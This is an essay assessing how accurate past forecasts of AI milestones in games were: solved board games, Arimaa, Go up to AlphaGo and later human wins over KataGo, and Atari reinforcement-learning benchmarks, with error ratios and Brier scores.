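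In 1994 Allis estimated that games with up to about 10¹¹ positions could be solved by listing every position. Nine men's morris has about 10¹⁰, and Ralph Gasser solved it in 1993. Awari has about 10¹², which is over the limit, but Allis thought two terabytes of disk space would be enough to solve it. He expected this to take several more years only because nobody considered it a high priority. Solving Awari was therefore close to feasible well before anyone did it.

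A game can be solvable even if it has a large number of positions. Go-moku has up to about 10¹⁰⁵ positions, but its first player can make a chain of threats that each leave the opponent almost no choice of reply. A program that follows these chains can ignore nearly all the other positions.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to list with the computers of the time, but captures gradually remove pieces from the board. A program can therefore work backwards from finished games, storing the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. A second search runs forward from the opening until it reaches these stored positions. In Othello, players add a disc on almost every turn, so there are no small endgames to store, and the game has no sudden wins like those in go-moku. In 1994, Allis concluded that checkers was likely to be a game that could be solved. He called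 the chances of solving Othello in the near future "extremely remote", and thought it might happen in the coming decades only if someone discovered a previously unknown structure in the game.

Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992, with two wins, four losses and 33 draws. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of his health while the score was level, according to *Mark Rubery Chess*. Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, was also trying to solve the game. His computers had been working on it since 1989, apart from a break between 1997 and 2001. The second list's forecast that somebody would solve checkers by 2010 therefore dates from a time when the main project had stopped. Schaeffer's team finished in April 2007, after eighteen and a half years, according to Plus' *Game over for checkers*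 (2007), and showed that perfect play leads to a draw.

Michael Buro's Othello program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997. Solving the game took until 2023, when Hiroki Takizawa proved that it is also a draw. In his announcement, republished as *Othello is finally solved*, he notes that he had to examine far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted.

These dates allow a comparison with the chess forecasts. The lists give deadlines, so the ratios below treat the time until each deadline as the forecast wait.

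| Milestone | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari solved, from 1990 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Checkers solved, from 2000 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Othello solved, from 2000 | 10 | 23 | 2.3 |

Allis's vaguer forecast for Othello was better than the one van den Herik helped to make six years later, which missed by thirteen years. Van den Herik had also supervised the thesis that contained Allis's forecast.

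### What a complete list can measure

The two lists help show how often forecasters fail because they include correct predictions that nobody quotes, such as the prediction that nine men's morris would be solved. A collection of famous failed forecasts leaves these out, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate. The lists suggest that experts who knew the programs well were right more often than not about the next ten years.

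These forecasts also give a better idea of the size of a typical error. In 1990, the Deep Thought team suggested that its machine might beat the world chess champion as soon as 1992, while Allis and colleagues predicted that programs would equal him by 2000. Their list was less optimistic than the machine builders and less pessimistic than the sceptics who believed success was decades away. The clear failures on the two lists lean slightly towards optimism, since three forecasts overestimated the programs and one underestimated them.

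The lists gave no probabilities, so they can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated. Forecasters would have put Othello in the same row whether they were nearly certain of the outcome or thought it only slightly more likely than not. The thirty entries also aren't independent tests, because they cover only twenty different games and van den Herik worked on both lists, so a mistaken assumption could affect many entries at once. In addition, people were already writing programs for these games. Progress would probably have been slower on a game that interested no programmers.

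### Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers

The forecast for Arimaa came before the game itself. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002 in response to Kasparov's defeat. He wanted a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set and enjoy as much as chess, but that would be much harder for computers.

In Arimaa, each player has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, and arranges them freely on the two nearest rows. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a piece on one of the four trap squares leaves the board if no friendly piece is next to it. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side.

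An Arimaa player has about 17,000 legal moves per turn on average, because a turn can combine four steps in many ways. Allis's estimate for chess is about 35. Wu points out in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that the number of moves alone would make the game hard for humans too. But pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly and people can plan ahead and recognize familiar patterns. Captures are also harder to arrange than in chess, which leaves many positions where long-term judgement matters more than calculation.

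Syed offered a prize of at least $10,000, open until 2020, for a program that could defeat three selected human players in an official match, with at least three games against each. The program had to run on an ordinary computer that anyone could buy, which ruled out special chips like Deep Blue's. Programs competed every year for the right to challenge the humans. On the Arimaa website, the organizers said they were confident that the game would remain "the domain of humans for years to come". They hoped the prize would lead to radically different ways of reproducing human skill in software.

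If the 2020 deadline for Syed's prize offer is read as a forecast, it implies a wait of about 17 years from 2003. David Wu's program Sharp won the prize on 18 April 2015, after about 12 years, which gives an error ratio of 0.7. The deadline is not a median date, however, since Syed may have expected to keep his money for much longer or thought it worth losing.

| Challenge matches | Computer wins | Human wins |
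|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 3 | 40 |
| 2009–2014 | 12 | 42 |
| 2015 | 7 | 2 |

A forecaster who saw only the first two rows could have made two quite different predictions. Programs had failed eleven times in a row, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/13, or 8%, chance of success in 2015 and a 29% chance of at least one success in the five challenges left before 2020.

Trend extrapolation gives an earlier date. Under the Elo formula, winning 3 games in 43 corresponds to a rating about 450 points below the human defenders, and 12 in 54 to about 218 points below. The midpoints of the two periods are 5.5 years apart, so programs were gaining

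(450 − 218) / 5.5 ≈ 42 points a year

At that rate, computers would have closed the remaining gap with the defenders in 218 / 42 ≈ 5.2 years, in late 2016. The estimate is fragile, because two more computer wins in the early years would have moved the date to 2020, and the defenders changed from year to year. Even so, it would have given a forecaster in 2014 good reason to think that computers had a serious chance of winning the prize.

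Lack of effort also contributed to the slow start. Wu notes that David Fotland's program Bomb won every computer championship up to 2008, although Fotland had stopped working on it after 2005. From 2009, several programmers competed for the title and their programs improved steadily.

Sharp then improved much faster than the trend. In fast games against its own older versions, it gained at least 200 Elo points before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the 2015 one. In 2014 the computer side had won two games out of nine, which again corresponds to a deficit of about 218 points. A program 400 points stronger would win 6.7 games out of nine on average, and Sharp won seven. The agreement between these figures is partly chance, because gains against a program's own older versions don't always carry over to human opponents. Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck. But Sharp had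 also shown its strength before the match, winning all 18 of its games in that year's computer tournaments and 28 of its 30 screening games against human players.

The improvement came from methods that chess programs had long used. Sharp searched ahead with alpha-beta pruning, which saves the most work when a program examines the best moves first. Wu found better ways to pick out promising moves from the thousands available. Sharp could then search the others less deeply, giving one a full search only if it looked good in the shallower search. Wu knew of no one who had made this work well in Arimaa before. He also worked hard on how the program scored positions.

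Other programmers had tried approaches closer to what Syed hoped for, including one that matched patterns and plans and considered as few as five moves in each position. None had much success. A forecaster who believed that Arimaa needed a radically new idea would have expected a long wait, as Levy did for chess in 1973.

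## Go from 1997 to 2017

Go did need new ideas. Deep search on fast hardware had worked for chess but never produced a strong Go program. Go programs became strong only after programmers found different ways to search and to judge positions.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Judging who is ahead in an unfinished game is an even harder problem for programmers. Counting pieces works fairly well in chess, but in Go, whether a group of stones is safe can depend on a fight that ends dozens of moves later.

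Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and move toward 1 kyu as they improve. Strong amateurs rank from 1 dan to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9. When two players are unequal, the weaker one can start with a handicap of extra stones on the board.

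### Forecasts before AlphaGo

On 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the New York Times published an article on computer Go by George Johnson. In it, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. This fairly described how weak the programs were, but not how fast they were improving.

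In the same year, the computer scientist John Tromp bet the programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat Tromp in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp was a good amateur, so beating him was a much easier milestone than Hut's. Tromp won the bet in December 2010 by beating the program Many Faces of Go 4–0. In a second match in January 2012, the program Zen beat him 3–1.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the Deep Blue team, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in October 2007 that he believed someone could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue.

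By then Rémi Coulom, a French programmer, had introduced a better method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, in his program Crazy Stone. To judge a move, the program plays many quick, partly random games from that point to the end and counts the wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well. The program no longer needs to score unfinished positions, because a finished game has a clear winner.

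Progress was quick at first. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 Zen did so with only four stones. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years.

Then progress slowed. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda, but it still needed a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz, who covered the match for Wired, asked Coulom when a program would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Two months after that article appeared, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that at this rate they might beat the world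 champion in about a decade.

Others expected a shorter wait. When Brundage asked in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who attended a gathering of game-AI experts at about that time, recalled a general view that Google or another large company could speed up progress if it made a concerted effort.

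### Three matches and the error ratios

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was already making that effort with AlphaGo, a program that combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. The policy network identified plausible moves so the search could ignore most others. The value network estimated each side's chance of winning from an unfinished position, a judgement that earlier programmers had never managed to write down as rules. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on human games from an online Go server, then on games the program played against itself.

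AlphaGo won three matches against professionals, all without a handicap:

- In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move.
- In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players in the game's history, 4–1.
- In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0.

In the first match, a program beat a professional on even terms for the first time. It is less clear which of the other two counts as beating the world champion, because Go has several international titles and Lee was no longer ranked first in 2016. Grace takes 2017 as the date of superhuman play. Three wins over Ke did not prove that AlphaGo was better than him, but in October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke in May. If the May version could win more than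 11% of its games against Ke, the new one would probably win more than half.

The table gives each forecast's error ratio against all three matches.

| Made | Forecaster | What was to happen | Forecast wait (years) | Ratio to Fan Hui match | Ratio to Lee Sedol match | Ratio to Ke Jie match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | computer beats humans | 100 or more | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1997 | Darren Cook | program beats Tromp | about 13 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
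| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | world-champion strength | within 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | superhuman play | 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | win without a handicap | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | program beats world champion | about 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | superhuman play | at most 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The Fan Hui match settles only Coulom's forecast, for a ratio of 0.1. Cook's forecast is measured against Zen's win over Tromp in 2012, not against an AlphaGo match. His ratio was about 1.1, so the forecast was fairly good, although he lost his money on it. The other five are best measured against the Ke Jie match or, on a looser reading, the Lee Sedol match.

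Most of these errors were overestimates of the wait, whereas the chess machine builders expected success too soon. Coulom had invented the leading method and still expected a wait about seven times as long as the actual one. Hsu, who had worked on chess rather than Go, got the date almost exactly right but expected the wrong method to succeed, so his forecast is weaker evidence of skill than its accuracy suggests.

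The table may also exaggerate how pessimistic experts were. After AlphaGo's first win, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected such a win to take another decade or more. Brundage replied that he knew of no rigorous survey and that such claims rested on arguably cherry-picked opinions. The most pessimistic quotations became famous because AlphaGo proved them wrong, just as Simon and Newell's prediction became famous because no computer became champion by the time they had forecast.

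### What forecasters expected of the Lee Sedol match

DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result secret for more than three months and published it on 27 January 2016. Most of the change in forecasters' opinions came after this announcement. On a Metaculus question that covered only 2016, the probability of a computer victory rose from roughly 20% to 90%. The odds went from 4 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour, a 36-fold increase.

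By early February people could forecast the Lee Sedol match itself. On Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, the probability that AlphaGo would win stayed fairly stable and was 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game. The Metaculus forecast was 64%. A 65% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.12, well below the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

More than four-fifths of the people who answered the Metaculus question on AlphaGo's match against Lee gave AlphaGo a better than 20% chance. The 20% figure often quoted for that match dates from before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui, so people who say the Lee match showed forecasters how wrong they were are confusing the two events. Some individuals did still say 20% in February, possibly including some "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

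Even a 65% forecast assumed some further progress. DeepMind had rated the October version of AlphaGo at about 3140 Elo, and Lee's rating was about 3500. A 360-point gap gives the weaker player an 11% chance of winning each game, and only about a 1% chance of winning at least three games out of five. Forecasters were therefore mostly predicting how much DeepMind could improve the program in five months.

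Brundage tried to estimate this the day before the match. DeepMind had tested how AlphaGo's rating rose with more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks quickly, at two seconds per move. He extended that relationship to the equivalent of five minutes per move and got a rating of about 3500, equal to Lee's. DeepMind had also hired Fan Hui and was working on the algorithms, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

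### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the Fan Hui result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage accepted it was impressive but thought much of the jump came from hardware and effort. Crazy Stone ran on a few dozen CPUs and was largely the work of one person. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including computer Go experts, and its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.

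DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, published in Nature in January 2016, put AlphaGo and its rivals on one Elo scale, which makes it possible to test both views. On that scale, 230 points equal about one amateur dan, or about a year of earlier progress at Bostrom's rate of one dan a year.

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1929 | 0 |
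| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, as used against Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3168 | 5.4 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was more than five years ahead of the trend, but the smallest version, which ran on a single GPU, was only about a year ahead. Brundage pointed out that the smallest version might not have been stronger than the latest rival programs, which the comparison left out. An experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan on the online server in January 2016, and a Facebook program had reached 5 dan after gaining two or three dan in a few months. Both had reportedly started using neural networks.

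But the huge cluster added less to AlphaGo's strength than its size suggests. Going from one GPU to eight, which fit in one machine, added 709 Elo points, while going from eight to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only 278. The single-GPU version is also a weak baseline, because AlphaGo ran its networks on GPUs and one was too few to keep up with the search. Facebook's program had fewer CPUs than the single-machine AlphaGo but far more GPUs, up to 64, and was still weaker. DeepMind must therefore have had better networks or used them better.

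Later versions greatly strengthen the case against a pure hardware explanation. In a 2017 paper, DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee at 3739. It ran on 48 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The next major version, AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie, ran on four TPUs and was rated 4858. It was more than 1,100 points stronger with a twelfth as many chips. Ratings based largely on games between versions of one program can exaggerate progress, but not enough to reverse this result.

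The figures count only the hardware that AlphaGo used while playing. DeepMind also used a great deal of computing power for training, which few other Go programmers could have afforded. Brundage had also raised a doubt about data, because AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. DeepMind removed that doubt in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. This was the version that beat AlphaGo Master in 89 of 100 games. It still needed millions of games to learn, so it did not reach a separate milestone in the 2016 expert survey, learning Go from as few games as a human plays.

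The handicap matches give one estimate of how early AlphaGo was. From August 2008 to March 2012, the handicap that programs needed against professionals fell from nine stones to four, or about 1.4 stones a year. Extending that line gives an even win in early 2015, just before the Fan Hui match. Including the disappointing 2014 result lowers the rate to 0.9 stones a year and moves the date to late 2018. A forecaster using all the evidence available in March 2014 would therefore have expected to wait four and a half years. The actual wait was a year and a half. That is an error ratio of 0.3, still better than Coulom's 0.1.

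In October 2015 Crazy Stone was rated about 1,570 points below Lee Sedol, a gap that would take nearly seven years to close at one dan a year. Another estimate, based on these ratings, is therefore that a program would beat Lee in 2022, six years later than AlphaGo did. Including the newer programs from Zen's developers and Facebook would make the estimate earlier, perhaps by a year or two.

So AlphaGo did break the trend that one-person and two-person teams had set on modest hardware. Brundage replied that this was the wrong trend to use once a large company had joined in, and that nobody had worked out what the right one would look like. This is a good criticism of the forecasters, but it can't show that AlphaGo was on schedule. We can't use ratings to separate the effect of a larger team from that of better ideas, because the larger team also came up with those ideas.

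Hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from a rating of about 2200 (amateur) to well over 3000 (professional). Brundage also suggested from this that humans might occupy a fairly small band of possible skill, which a program could cross in one leap. This is compatible with Grace's dates, which show Go programs taking more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Small teams needed decades to cross most of the band, and a large laboratory crossed the last part in a couple of years. A forecaster therefore had to estimate when such a laboratory would take an interest in Go, and the rating series contained no information about that.

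### Human wins since 2023

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match. Since then, the strongest program anyone can download has been KataGo, which normally beats the best professionals easily.

In 2022 researchers trained programs to find KataGo's weaknesses. Scientific American reported that these programs regularly beat KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the programs. In the best-known attack, the player builds a small safe group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

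People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had worked with the researchers, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15, as Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* reported in March 2023. Under the Elo formula, that result would put him about 460 points above a program that beats professionals. No single rating scale can describe this, because a scale like Elo treats strength as one quantity. It would therefore predict that Pelrine should also beat the champion, Ke Jie, against whom he would have no chance. The researchers later tested several defences, including training KataGo against the attack, and found new attacks that still won most of the time.

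On 5 September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo. The match had ended in Seoul on 21 July. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second, and won the third by 11.5 points, according to the Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*.

Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds for each move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The report values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo made up about 12.5 points of his head start in that game, but only 5.5 in the third.

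In *go lives*, the game designer Lantz calls two stones a slight advantage, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. Before AlphaGo, professionals said the best human would need about three stones against a perfect player. By that standard, a win with two against a program as strong as KataGo is a real achievement, and it surprised people who had assumed the program was further ahead. But three games are too few to measure the gap well, and the time limits favoured Shin.

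Shin did not use the 2022 trick. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He then protected his lead. He later said that beating AI on even terms was impossible at this point, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*.

The milestone of beating the best human in an even match has therefore held since 2017. A forecast worded as "no human can beat the best Go programs" would have seemed settled that year, but an amateur reopened the question six years later. It is unknown whether AlphaGo met that standard, because DeepMind retired it before anyone discovered the attack.

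## Atari games and the extrapolation of scores

Forecasters could not tell from the ratings of Go programs when a large laboratory would take an interest in the game, but they knew that DeepMind had been working on Atari games since 2013. Its researchers and others kept publishing scores on the same set of games, and in 2016 and 2017 Miles Brundage extrapolated those scores to forecast later ones. He stated his ranges in advance and graded himself afterwards, so his forecasts are an unusually clear test of trend extrapolation.

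### How the scores work

The Atari 2600 was a popular games console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013, lets a program receive the console's screen image and send joystick commands. Researchers usually test programs on 57 games.

The programs learn by *reinforcement learning*: they try actions, receive points and adjust their play to score more. DeepMind's DQN, published in Nature in February 2015, uses a neural network that takes the last four frames and estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random in case another action works better. Researchers train a new copy on each game, normally with the same settings.

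To compare games with very different points systems, researchers put each score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester:

normalized score = 100 × (program − random) / (tester − random)

In Breakout, for example, random play scores 1.6 points and the tester scored 30. The program Rainbow (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) scored 417.5, or 1,464% on this scale.

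A few such games can dominate the mean. Rainbow's score in Atlantis was about 5,200%, which alone adds 92 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. Researchers therefore tend to prefer the median, the score in the 29th-best game.

The median also depends on how each test game begins. With *no-op starts*, the program does nothing for a short, random time at the beginning of the game and then plays. With *human starts*, it takes over from a position in an expert's game, which is harder because it may never have encountered that position in training. Rainbow's median was 223% with no-op starts and 153% with human starts.

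### A straight line and an exponential

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best published scores against their dates. He drew a straight line through the medians, which assumes that programs gain the same number of percentage points every year, and an exponential curve, which assumes that their scores grow by the same factor every year. He had no firm reason to prefer either, so he forecast the range between them. In May he gave this range as roughly 190–250% for the best median at the end of 2016, with no-op starts.

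Two DeepMind papers that November seemed to confirm the forecast. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) reported a median of 250% for the program UNREAL, and *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) reported 145.6% for PGQL. Brundage judged that these scores were roughly at the top and bottom of his range, and that the forecast "seems to have been about right".

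That was generous, because PGQL's score was well below 190% and UNREAL had the advantage that Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random settings on each game and averaged the best three. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists UNREAL's 250% as a human-starts score and gives 331% for no-op starts, the condition in the forecast. The best earlier no-op score in its comparison that used the same settings for every game was 172%. The outcome was therefore either 172% or 331%, both outside the range.

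For 2017 Brundage used the same method with the new scores added. Two human-starts scores a year apart are enough to show the arithmetic. The best program in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) had a median of 128% in November 2015, and UNREAL had 250% in November 2016. Extending them by another year gives

straight line: 250 + (250 − 128) = 372%

exponential: 250 × (250 / 128) = 488%

Brundage, who had more data and drew his lines by eye, gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%. He gave a 60% chance to a score of 400–500%, which he thought would take exponential progress. He also gave a 60% chance to a mean score of 1,500–4,000%, up from PGQL's 877%.

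### A hit that took a hundred times as much play

Brundage marked all three forecasts true. For the mean score, he relied on 2017 results that were above 1,500% and used about 300 million frames of play per game, somewhat more than usual. The two forecasts of the median score came true because Ape-X, a program that Horgan and colleagues built at DeepMind, had a median of 434%. Ape-X runs 360 copies of itself at once, each with a different tendency to act at random. A single learner trains mainly on the experiences that its current estimates predict least accurately.

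| Program | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts | Frames per game | Hardware per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% | 200 million | 1 GPU |
| Ape-X | 434% | 358% | 22.8 billion | 376 CPU cores, 1 GPU |

Rainbow had trained on the equivalent of 39 days of play per game at the console's 60 frames a second, and Ape-X on 12 years. Bellemare, who helped Brundage grade the forecasts, thought such results partly measured "the availability of resources to AI researchers". He said all three forecasts would be false if only programs with comparable computing power counted. Rainbow's median was below 300%, and its mean of 874% was no better than PGQL's a year earlier.

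The forecasts didn't specify computing power, so Brundage could fairly mark them true. They also didn't specify the starting condition, and Ape-X's score of 358% with human starts would have made the 400–500% forecast false.

The choice of data also mattered. Suppose a forecaster had left out UNREAL, because its settings were chosen for each game, and had drawn a straight line from DQN's 79% in February 2015 to 172%, the best comparable score at the end of 2016. The line reaches 223% at the end of 2017, exactly Rainbow's score, and an exponential reaches 263%. An exact match from two points is luck, but it suggests that progress on a fixed budget was fairly steady. Brundage's higher range relied on UNREAL, and it came true because another program played over a hundred times as much.

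### The Brier score for games alone

Brundage's published Brier score of 0.22 (0.21 without the sub-prediction he had excluded) covers his forecasts about AI in general, eight of which concern games or game-like environments.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Came true? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
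| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| A program matches A3C's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| Over 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| Over 120% in Labyrinth | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| A top-three StarCraft program uses deep learning | 60% | no | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.47, for a Brier score of 0.18. Six of the eight forecasts (75%) came true, and their average probability was 69%, so he was slightly underconfident if anything. He did worse on the three forecasts that weren't about games, where his Brier score was 0.28.

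Eight forecasts are a small sample, and the first three are not independent. The 400–500% range is part of the 300–500% range, so the second forecast could not come true without the first, and better Atari programs tend to raise both the mean and the median. Counting these three forecasts as one, with their average squared gap of 0.12, raises the score to 0.21. If Bellemare's condition of comparable computing power had applied, all three would have failed and the score for the eight would be 0.31, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

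The data-efficiency forecast was nearly as hard to settle. Nobody could find a published figure for how many frames A3C, a DeepMind program from 2016, had used to reach its median score. Bellemare first assumed 320 million, in which case Rainbow had needed about 7–8% as much data and just missed the target. He then compared learning curves and scores from two other papers, raised his estimate to about a billion frames, and concluded that Rainbow had met the target.

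Brundage noticed that his extrapolations had done better than the forecasts he based on experts' opinions or on how fashionable a field was, and that whenever he was wrong, he had overestimated progress. This is weaker evidence of optimism than it sounds, because several forecasts had no upper limit. For example, a score of 1,000% in Labyrinth would have counted as a success, even though he would have badly underestimated the programs.

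### Montezuma's Revenge

The worst of the eight forecasts was about one game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player guides an explorer through levels of 24 rooms and gets no points until the explorer has made a long series of correct moves in the first room. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN still scored zero after 200 million frames.

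A program that explores by acting at random has almost no chance in this game. Suppose the first points required only ten correct choices in a row from 18 possible actions. Random play would find them about once in 18¹⁰, or 3.6 trillion, attempts. Playing a hundred times as much would offset fewer than two of the ten choices, because each choice multiplies the expected number of attempts by 18. In the real game, many routes lead to the first points, but they all take far more than ten actions. Until the program scores, it has no way to learn which actions are better than others.

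The general trend did not help predict scores on Montezuma's Revenge, because a median over 57 games can keep rising while the worst 28 stay at zero. Rainbow did well on other games but scored 384 points on this one, against the human tester's 4,753, or 8% on the normalized scale. Ape-X, which ran many copies that behaved differently, reached 2,500 points, or 52%.

Scores on the game itself gave more reason for optimism. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave a program bonus rewards for reaching screens it had rarely encountered. After 50 million frames it had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the same program without bonuses. After 100 million, its average score was 3,439 points, or 72% of the human score. Brundage set the threshold for 2017 at 120%, about 5,700 points, and put the chance of reaching it at 70%. A straight line from DQN's zero in early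 2015 through the 2016 score would have crossed that threshold in the spring of 2017.

A straight line is a poor model for scores in this game, because they jump when a program gets past an obstacle and can then stay flat for a long time. Brundage later attributed his mistake instead to relying too much on a few experts who were optimistic about AI progress.

His wording was ambiguous here too, because he hadn't said whether the threshold applied to a program's average score or its best run. The 2016 program had a peak score of 6,600 points, or 139%, so counting best runs would have made the forecast true before he published it. He noticed this only afterwards, decided to use averages, and marked the forecast false.

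A program passed the tester's score in May 2018. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) avoided most of the exploration problem by giving its program recordings of an expert playing. A quarter of each training batch came from the expert's games and the rest from the program's own. The program was the first to complete the first level using deep reinforcement learning, and it averaged 29,384 points, or 621% of the tester's score. When Pohlen and colleagues removed the recordings, scores fell sharply in the sparse-reward games they tested. An earlier program that also learned from demonstrations had reached 4,638 points, just below the tester's score. Later in 2018, programs passed the tester without demonstrations.

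Brundage had given a 70% chance of success within twelve months, and Pohlen's result came after between sixteen and seventeen. Dividing the actual wait by his twelve-month deadline gives an error ratio of 1.4. That understates the error, because a 70% chance within a year implies an earlier median date. Assuming a constant hazard rate, his median wait was seven months, which gives a ratio of 2.4.

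### Agent57 and the last few games

By 2019 the best programs scored far above the tester in most games but still failed completely in a few. Two DeepMind programs, MuZero and R2D2, scored above 100% in 51 and 52 of the 57 games. In March 2020, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) reported the first program to pass 100% in all 57.

Besides sparse rewards, delayed rewards remained a difficulty. In Skiing, the program must steer through gates on a downhill run, and each gate it misses adds a five-second penalty. The program receives its score only at the end, so it has to work out which of its many actions caused the penalties.

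Agent57 receives bonuses for novelty, measured both within a single game and over the whole of training. It learns 32 styles of play, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty relative to points and in how far ahead they count rewards, from roughly 100 steps to 10,000. At the start of each game, a separate controller chooses a style, favouring those that have recently scored well. The program can therefore explore a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and very little in games where exploration doesn't help. Badia and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict points and novelty, which made learning more stable.

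Agent57 needed even more play than Ape-X, reaching its final scores after 90 billion frames per game, or more than 47 years at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored 3,094 points in Alien after a billion frames, less than half the tester's score, and 252,890 after 90 billion. The paper also introduced a successor, MEME, which scored 41,049 in the same game after 200 million frames.

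### Had Agent57 met the experts' milestone?

In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The median answers gave this a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. A few days after the Agent57 announcement, Grace (2020) argued in *Atari early* that the milestone had probably been reached already. She considered the testers, the program's prior knowledge, the choice of games and any other problems with the result.

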